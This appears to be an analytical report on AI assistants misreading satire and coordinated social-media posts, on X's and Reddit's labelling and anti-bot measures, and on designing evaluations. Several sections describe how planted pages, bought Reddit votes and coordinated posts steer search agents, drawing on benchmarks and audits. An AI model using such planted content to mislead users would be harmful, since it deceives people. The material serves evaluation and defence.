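X's parody labels appear on both an account's profile and its posts, as The Hill's *X will now label parody accounts* reported at their launch. Account owners applied the labels themselves. When the option was new, Front Office Sports looked at dozens of accounts posing as the basketball reporter Shams Charania. None had the label, which X did not yet seem to be displaying, but most also didn't have the word "parody" anywhere in their profiles.

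X tightened the rules in April 2025. Under X's *Authenticity* (2025), a parody, commentary or fan account that depicts someone else must meet four requirements:

- It carries X's label.
- Its profile picture is not identical to the one used by the person or organisation it depicts.
- Its name begins with a word such as "parody", "fake", "fan" or "commentary".
- Its profile description also includes such a word.

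The third requirement is probably the most useful to an assistant. Search software may leave out a badge, but a word in the account's name appears wherever the name does. Schuster and colleagues found that models trust official-sounding sources. The word "Parody" in a name like "Parody City Transport" could offset that trust by giving a model a reason to doubt the account.

An assistant also shouldn't treat the label as proof of a joke, because fan and commentary accounts carry it too. A fan account that reports a player's injury may be right. The first word of the account's name is more informative than the label, since it may show whether the account is a fan account or a parody.

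Labels can only help if the model uses them, and there is little evidence on whether models do. In experiments by Reichman and colleagues, sarcasm tags alone helped only slightly, even though every passage was accurately tagged, whereas many jokes on X have no label.

### An election result before the polls closed

Some satirists post under their own names, and X's four requirements may not apply to them. On the morning of 3 November 2026, an X account announced that Fox News was the first network to call Georgia's Senate race, and that it had called it for Stacey Abrams. Lead Stories' *Fox News Did NOT Call Georgia Senate Race For Stacey Abrams* (2026) reports that the polls would not close for about another 12 hours. Abrams was not on the ballot, and a Fox spokesperson said the image in the post was not real.

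The account describes itself as satire in its profile, but the post began with "BREAKING". An assistant that received the post without the profile would not have seen the satire label.

It could still have rejected the claim by checking the list of candidates or the time. Thousands of news outlets use the Associated Press's race calls, and the AP does not call a race before the polls are due to close. But if the joke had named a real candidate and appeared an hour after voting ended, neither check would have exposed it. A published correction would not have helped at first either. The fact-check cites web pages archived after 3 pm local time, so it apparently came out at least eight hours after the post.

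The case shows how easily an assistant could miss a satire label, but Lead Stories mentions no AI answer that repeated the claim.

### How a copied joke loses its label

A screenshot of a joke can leave out the label that identifies it as one. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit data centres owned by the Russian internet company Yandex. A fake post then showed Donald Trump's Truth Social account displaying a Yandex error message, as if the account ran on Russian servers. Lead Stories' *Trump's Truth Social Account Did NOT Post 503 'Service Unavailable' Error* (2026) found that the fake had apparently come from a political humour account.

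An X user shared the fake post as a picture and added only the word "Concerning". The new post had a different author, so checking the author's profile would not lead back to the humour account. An assistant that can't see pictures would receive only that one word, which doesn't mention Trump or Yandex. One that can read pictures would find what looks like a post by the president, with no sign that it began as a joke.

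Even a satire label inside the picture may be lost when a story is reshared. *Arizona Sen. Mark Kelly Is NOT Dropping Bid For Re-Election* (Tereszcuk, 2026) describes a made-up story from a network of satire sites. The Facebook page's profile and the picture both carried the words "nothing on this page is real". Nearly four weeks later, an account on X shared the story without the satire label. The network also writes headlines that provoke conservatives into sharing stories they haven't read, so its jokes work best when some people miss the label.

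| Invented story | Where the satirist had marked it | How an assistant could miss the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News calls the Georgia race | In the account's profile | It reads only the post |
| Senator Kelly drops out | In the profile and the picture | It finds the copy on X |
| Georgia counted ballots twice in 2020 | On a separate page of personal details | It reads the post and the main profile |

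The last story, described in Lead Stories' *COMEDIAN Posted Hundreds Of Thousands Of 2020 Ballots In Georgia Were Counted* (2026), had a byline and a dateline like a news report and accused named officials of taking bribes. The author's details page listed him as a comedian and gave his birthday as 1 April. Few people would look there. An assistant that repeated the story could defame the officials.

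Automatic labels might survive copying better. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that X was testing software to tag posts that may be AI-generated. If the software examines the picture itself, it could tag every copy. That might have helped with a viral picture of a father wearing his wife's clothes to collect his son from school. Lead Stories traced the picture to an account with a satire label in *FAKE Image Of Dad Dressed In Wife's Clothes To Pick Up Son* (2026). But the software would miss jokes that people write or draw themselves, and people also use AI-generated pictures to illustrate true stories.

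### What X forbids people to copy

X also bans some of the methods used to manufacture trends. People may not run several accounts to boost a trending topic, or repeatedly post and delete the same content, as the attackers in Turkey did. Penalties include removing posts from search results and trends. This would also keep the posts out of Grok's input if Grok's searches exclude removed posts, but the policy doesn't mention Grok.

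The policy also bans copypasta when someone repeatedly posts identical or nearly identical text. A basketball fan who pasted the story about Klay Thompson's bricks once would apparently not break that rule, even if thousands of others did the same. X also expressly allows people to coordinate openly and sincerely to support a cause. Both choices protect ordinary users, but they mean an assistant must still deal with many copies that break no rule.

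### Reddit's search for fake people and fake enthusiasm

Reddit has concentrated on accounts and votes. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced a label for permitted automated accounts and checks on accounts that seem automated but lack the label. The checks would be "rare", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. An account's activity can trigger a check, as can technical signals such as how fast it posts. The owner can then prove that a person is present with a passkey (a login stored on a device) or a face scan. Reddit may restrict an account that fails.

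These checks can remove automated accounts from the material an assistant searches, but humans can post fake praise too. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) describes how University of Zurich researchers secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum over about four months. Some of the accounts claimed invented life experiences, and users reportedly did not notice. The experiment predates the new checks, but Novaknown argues that the accounts would have passed them because each had a researcher behind it. A hired writer posing as a satisfied customer would pass for the same reason.

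Reddit's other measure looks at the posts themselves. It uses language models to find covert marketing, such as the peptide sellers' posts, and coordinated promotion that its older systems missed. In July 2026 the company reported these results for its automated systems:

- They caught about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day.
- They blocked up to 23 million views of spam a day.
- They removed nearly 2 million fake votes a day.
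- They reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% in the first quarter of 2026.

News outlets disagree about the baseline for the last figure, a 20% fall. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) measures the fall from the same period a year earlier, while Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* measures it from the previous three months, which would mean much faster progress.

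Removing fake votes may matter most for assistants. Reddit Answers mostly uses comments that already have high scores, so buying votes improves a comment's chance of appearing in an answer, unless Reddit cancels the votes before the assistant searches. Novaknown found upvotes on sale for 2 cents each and estimated that about 40 cents' worth would lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. Those are sellers' prices, and they don't show how many of the votes Reddit cancels.

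Reddit's figures do not measure what assistants told people, and they count only the spam that Reddit recognises. A convincing fake review that nobody detects is counted as an ordinary post, yet this is the kind of spam most likely to influence a model's answer. The 20% fall is therefore reasonable evidence that people see less of the spam Reddit can identify, but weak evidence that AI answers contain less covert marketing.

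### Anonymity, wrongful removal and profit

Many people use Reddit because they can discuss an illness or an employer without giving their names. Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem* reported that Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian wanted something done about fake content but wrote that he didn't know "how to sell face-scanning to redditors". Huffman says in response that Reddit wants to know whether a person is behind an account, not who that person is. In Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, he promises that the checks won't show Reddit a user's real identity or show the outside firm doing the checks a user's Reddit username.

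That answers much of the objection where a passkey is enough. It is less reassuring where the law requires government ID, because people then have to trust the outside firm as well. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* notes that such checks deter real users along with bots. An assistant would also lose information, since people with a reason to hide their names sometimes have first-hand knowledge that nobody else will post.

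Reddit may also remove genuine users by mistake. It removes about 100,000 accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts, according to Business Standard's *Reddit may ask you to verify if you are human*. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, Reddit would shut out 1,000 genuine users a day. The true rate could be much lower, because many bots are obvious. InternetUA's *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (2026) mentions the risk to ordinary people who write with AI tools, but gives no count. Someone who posts rapid updates about a fire might also look automated. Letting this person prove they are human is better than removing them immediately, though the delay could keep the first reports out of an assistant's answer.

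The third objection is that Reddit profits from the posts it polices. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use Reddit's content. Novaknown argues that Reddit earns money from posts whether they are real or fake, and puts the Google deal at a reported $60 million a year, or about $15 million a quarter. Advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in the latest quarter, so its income depends far more on advertisers than on that deal.

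Advertisers and AI companies pay Reddit for genuine conversation, so it has a good reason to remove fake posts that these customers might notice. It has less reason to look for fakes nobody has noticed, or to publish an estimate of how many remain. Google can demote a website, and X and Reddit can restrict an account, but none of these penalties applies to a company whose assistant repeated a false post.

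## How to test these assistants

A test of an assistant that reads social media needs at least three measures:

- The *misreport rate* is the share of jokes that the assistant states as fact.
- The *false dismissal rate* is the share of real events that it treats as jokes or fakes.
- The *steering effect* is how much more often it states a claim when planted posts are present than when they are absent.

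If an assistant states a false claim in 30% of its answers with planted posts and in 8% without them, the steering effect is 22 percentage points. If another assistant states the same claim in 30% of its answers with the posts and in 28% without them, the effect is only 2 points. Testing only with planted posts would not show this difference, because both assistants would state the claim 30% of the time.

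### Why one rate misleads

Suppose testers give two assistants 100 joke clusters and 100 real events, where a cluster is a group of posts about one subject.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes stated as fact, out of 100 | 5 | 12 |
| Real events dismissed, out of 100 | 40 | 6 |
| Right answers, out of 200 | 155 (77.5%) | 182 (91%) |

A test made only of jokes would rank assistant A first, but it would also give a perfect score to an assistant that called every story a joke.

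Overall accuracy depends on the mix of subjects. If a share *p* of the subjects are jokes, A is wrong 0.05*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) of the time and B is wrong 0.12*p* + 0.06(1 − *p*) of the time. A makes fewer mistakes only when *p* is above 0.34 ÷ 0.41, or about 83%. A single trending page might contain that many jokes on some days, but people also ask assistants about many other things.

One mistake may also do more harm than the other. With equal numbers of jokes and real events, assistant A does less harm only if a misreport is nearly five times as bad as a false dismissal. That ratio might be fair for a story that accuses a named person of a crime, but not for a warning about a gunman at large. Testers should therefore publish both error rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

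An assistant could also bring both error rates to zero by calling every story unconfirmed, so a test needs to record how often the assistant gives a definite answer as well.

### Tests made only of false claims

NewsGuard's repeated audits show how much non-answers matter. In each round, according to its *AI False Claims Monitor*, analysts choose ten false claims spreading online. They ask each chatbot about every claim in a neutral, a leading and a malign version, for 30 prompts per chatbot. They class each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation.

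| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The headline of NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) refers to the rise in false answers from 18% to 35%. Over the same year, the share of claims that chatbots debunked also rose, from 51% to 65%. NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search, because chatbots that once declined to discuss the news began to look it up. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) adds non-responses to false answers to get a "fail rate", which fell from 49% to 35% over the same year.

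The false-answer rate also jumped by 15 points between July and August 2025. Much of that probably came from the choice of claims, because each round tests only ten. If every chatbot gave false answers to all three versions of one more claim, the rate would rise by 10 points. A change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence of a trend. In January 2026 the rate was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). The public page for the May audit gives no rate.

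NewsGuard usually reports only combined results because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, naming the worst product would distract from a problem that all of them share. It did name products in August 2025. Euronews reported that Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT in 40% and Perplexity in 47%. If each chatbot answered 30 prompts, Claude's figure comes from three answers and Gemini's from five. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

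Critics object to the leading and malign prompts. NewsGuard replies that some people bring false assumptions to a chatbot, and that propagandists use chatbots to write propaganda. Both points are true, but they are a reason to publish a separate rate for each kind of prompt. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, because it is launching its own AI answer service and promotes it by pointing to other chatbots' errors.

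The greater limitation here is that the audits test only false claims. A chatbot that rejected everything would pass, so the audits can't measure how often chatbots dismiss true claims.

NPR's test with NewsGuard in July 2026 has the same gap, but its grading is more informative. Reviewers checked whether the opening of an answer was accurate, whether the body accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether the answer reached the right conclusion. They graded an answer as a debunk if it met all three criteria, a complete failure if it met none, and "muddled" if it met one or two. Grading the opening separately is useful because many people read only that part.

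Google's AI summaries debunked most of the false claims and did better than Microsoft Bing's, with DuckDuckGo's in between. However, Google displayed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, while Bing displayed one for fewer than half, so Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

A Google spokesperson told NPR that many of the "failed" answers had given useful context and links, and that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. The point about context is fair for muddled answers, and reporting them as a separate category would address it. Google is also right that rare questions can't give an error rate for everyday searches. But they are the easiest to manipulate with planted content, so a test of manipulation has to include them.

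Microsoft said its AI responses were grounded in search results. After NPR shared the failed questions with the company, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said it had also updated some of its answers. These changes help people who ask those questions, but they make the questions useless for retesting, because a better score could mean that the product had improved or only that someone had dealt with those 30 questions.

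### Tests of ordinary news questions

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test assistants on questions audiences had actually searched for. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

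The table shows the percentage of each assistant's answers that had significant problems. The factual accuracy figures are calculated from the study's counts and exclude misquotations.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 | 14 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 | 18 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 | 20 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 | 16 |

Gemini had by far the most problems but the fewest serious factual errors. Most of its problems were missing links or links that didn't support the answer. The 45% figure that news reports often repeat does not mean that 45% of answers were false.

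When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini relied on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a comedy segment from the broadcaster, and repeated a lewd joke from it as fact. It also altered a quotation and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of this. Radio France's evaluator objected that the answer used the broadcaster's name without mentioning that the source was humorous. The test may have contributed to the error, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible.

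The study also found that an assistant had denied a real event. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been stuck and suggested that the user was thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a similar answer.

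The grading form had no category for either mistake. Journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, opinion presented as fact, editorialising and context. The answer based on satire failed on several of these. The study therefore gives an example of each mistake but doesn't measure how often either occurs.

The choice of questions probably made the test easier in one respect. The organisers favoured subjects that most of the broadcasters had covered, which excluded data voids, and they had to settle the list well in advance, which excluded most stories that were still developing. Each broadcaster asked each assistant each question only once, so the results don't show how much answers vary between attempts. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since assistants use their work and may take away their audience.

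In October 2025 the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so it had apparently not completed another round. Only the BBC's own results allow a comparison over time. Its share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second.

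In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more recent news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they used software to turn that day's BBC reports in six languages into multiple-choice questions, 2,100 in all. Six chatbots answered them with web search on. Gemini 3 Flash did best, answering 95.6% correctly.

For four of the chatbots, the researchers also changed a detail in some of the American and Canadian questions, such as who had made a statement, so that each changed question assumed something false.

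| Chatbot | Correct on all ordinary questions | Correct on questions with a false assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% |

Detecting a false assumption did not guarantee a correct answer. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false assumptions, while Grok detected only 59% but often found the right facts anyway. Similarly, some models can explain satire and still treat part of it as true. A test should therefore grade the answer as well as whether the model recognised the false assumption or the satire.

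The ranking partly reflects which companies' tools can read the BBC. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. The BBC restricts copying by AI companies, so companies that comply are at a disadvantage on questions about BBC articles. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions, which may have helped it slightly. When the researchers removed the answer options in a smaller test, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average.

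Every question in this test came from an article that a BBC journalist had already written, so the test covers news after the first reports appear, and mostly facts stated in text. Grok could therefore score 95% and still make its errors about the wars and the Bondi attack, because many of its worst errors concerned pictures or came before reliable reports were available. More than 70% of the wrong answers in the test arose because the chatbot found no relevant source or relied on a different one.

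### Benchmarks that control the evidence

Researchers can't choose what an assistant will find when they audit a live product, but they can in benchmarks for *search agents*, models that run several searches to complete a task. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's yes-or-no answers with and without Google Search. In most of the differences the researchers reviewed, search had moved the agent toward endorsing a risky medical treatment, often because it had found an unreliable source such as a personal blog. This comparison measures the combined effect of all the search results, so it can't isolate the effect of one bad page.

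*The Synthetic Web* (2026) isolates the effect of a single page by replacing the internet with a small artificial one, made up of thousands of linked articles that the researchers have labelled as accurate or not. They put one plausible false article at the top of the search results and leave everything else the same, so any consistent change in the answers must come from that article. They also record which articles the agent opened and how confident it said it was.

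*DRNoise* (2026) uses a similar comparison for longer research tasks. An agent first attempts a task with clean documents and then with one misleading document added. The researchers look for tasks that the agent solved the first time but answered with the planted false value the second time. The first condition rules out tasks that were too hard, and the second rules out most unlucky guesses, since an agent is unlikely to arrive at that value by chance.

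A low success rate for planted content can be misleading if the agent never looked at that content. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which only eight runs of Llama 3, or 1.8% of the total, used the search tools enough to count as a real test. The planted material misled the model in seven of those eight. Averaged over all runs, seven failures would make the model look almost immune, so the paper reports both rates and describes such a model as untested. The same caution applies to Claude's good result on the hot-dog hoax.

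Agents can also fail without giving a wrong answer. *DeepStress* (2026) made sources look progressively less trustworthy. On a low-effort setting, the share of runs in which GPT-5 mini declined to answer rose from 14% to 22.5%. On a high-effort setting, it kept searching, and the share of runs that reached the search limit rose from 32% to 62.7%. A test that counted only wrong answers would miss both changes. Several open-weight agents hardly reacted to the warning signs.

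Controlling a test makes it less realistic. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which measures how often agents endorse manipulated web pages, relies partly on stored search results, and about 30% of those contain only a short extract. The researchers warn that their setup leaves out live ranking and page freshness, so their figures don't predict how often attacks would work on the real web. One of the tested models also graded the answers, although a grader from another company agreed with it on every case in a sample.

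These benchmarks measure steering much better than news audits do. But the benchmarks mostly use false articles and documents, not jokes or posts shown without their context.

### A test that replays real posts

Researchers could combine the strengths of these tests by saving real posts and replaying them to an assistant as if they were new. They would collect several hundred bursts of posts from the past year, covering both jokes and real events, for which the truth is now known. Each burst would include the posts' times, threads, images, account names and labels. For each one, the assistant would answer the same question three times, using only what was online ten minutes, an hour and a day after the burst began.

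The archive must exclude everything published after the moment the test recreates, because later fact-checks or news reports about an assistant's own mistake would give away the answer. It should include posts that people deleted afterwards, since the assistant could have retrieved them at the time. Because it would contain these deleted posts, the researchers should keep the archive private and replace ordinary users' names with invented ones of the same kind.

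A model may also know or guess the outcome without reading the posts. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, chatbots without search correctly answered 51% to 61% of five-option questions about news from after their training, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Testers could find out how much the posts contributed by asking open-ended questions and repeating the test without any posts.

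Graders would sort the answers as follows:

| Answer | If the posts are a joke | If the event is real |
|---|---|---|
| States the claim as fact | Misreport | Correct |
| Calls it a joke or a fake | Correct | False dismissal |
| Attributes it to users or calls it unconfirmed | Cautious | Cautious |
| Doesn't address the claim | Non-answer | Non-answer |

A cautious answer may be best after ten minutes but poor after a day, once the city has confirmed that the bridge is closed. Graders should report cautious answers separately for each point in time. They should also check whether the linked sources support the answer's claims. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, whose work NPR cites, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

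#### Matched versions

Some clusters should come in pairs that use the same words. In one version, "Bridge closed until further notice" comes from the parody account, with the picture of the duck and replies from people laughing. In the other, it comes from the real department, with a picture of barriers and replies from stuck drivers. The assistant gets credit only if it handles both correctly. An assistant that treated every post as serious would get half of the individual answers right but none of the pairs.

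The clue should vary so that a model can't pass just by looking for the word "parody". Researchers would have to write at least one version of most pairs, and invented sarcasm has proved easier for models than real sarcasm. The pairs are therefore better for finding which clues a model uses than for estimating its error rates, which should come from the real clusters.

#### Different shares of coordinated posts

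To measure how much coordinated posts can steer an assistant's answers, researchers could give it 20 posts per question and replace 0, 2, 6, 10 or 14 of them with coordinated posts that make a false claim. The coordinated posts would be identical in some sets and reworded in others. The results would show whether the assistant becomes gradually more likely to repeat the claim as coordinated posts are added, or repeats it only once they are in the majority.

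Every planted post in this design also replaces an honest one. A control run that replaces the same number of honest posts with harmless posts on another subject would separate the effect of the false claim from the effect of losing good evidence. The researchers should also run the test once with the posts placed directly in the model's input and once with the posts in a collection that the assistant has to search. The first version measures only whether the assistant adopts the claim, not whether it finds the posts.

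Some of the coordinated posts in the test should be true, like the tenants' complaints about a broken lift. Otherwise, an assistant could score well by ignoring all coordinated posts.

#### Repeated runs

An assistant can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, as *Stochastic lies* found in an audit of three earlier chatbots on Russian disinformation. Running each cluster five times would give a rough idea of how often an answer changes. But five answers about one joke are not five independent tests, so the test would still need a large number of clusters.

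A test needs enough clusters to distinguish real differences between assistants from chance. The misreport rates of assistants A and B differ by 7 points, but with 100 jokes the margin of error is about 8 points, so the difference could be chance. Their 34-point difference in false dismissals is too large to be chance, since its margin of error is about 11 points. Researchers would need roughly 250 jokes to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between misreport rates of 5% and 12%.

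With 250 jokes, 250 real events, three points in time and five runs, each assistant would produce 7,500 answers, not counting any tests of steering. Journalists in the EBU study sometimes needed hours to check one answer in full, but here a grader only has to decide how the answer treats a single claim. A language model could do most of the grading if it came from a different company than the assistant and people checked a sample of its grades.

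#### Live checks

A replay can't reproduce a company's current ranking, filters and settings. Outsiders would also have to run it through developer tools, where Grok agreed with fact-checkers more often than it did on X. Testers should therefore add a smaller set of live checks, asking the public products about new jokes and events within an hour and again at fixed times. Full Fact (2026) did something similar when it questioned chatbots before and after publishing its fact-checks. Because companies fix the failures they hear about, testers should use new questions in each round and keep them secret until it ends.

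In live checks, testers could also follow up by asking the assistant to look at the evidence again. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when he does this. Testers should score the second answer separately, because many people will never ask for it.

Trending summaries need another method because they appear without a user asking a question. Researchers could save a random sample from X's developer feed every day, along with the posts behind each summary, and check the summaries a week later. They could then estimate the error rate for all summaries, including the many that no journalist writes about.
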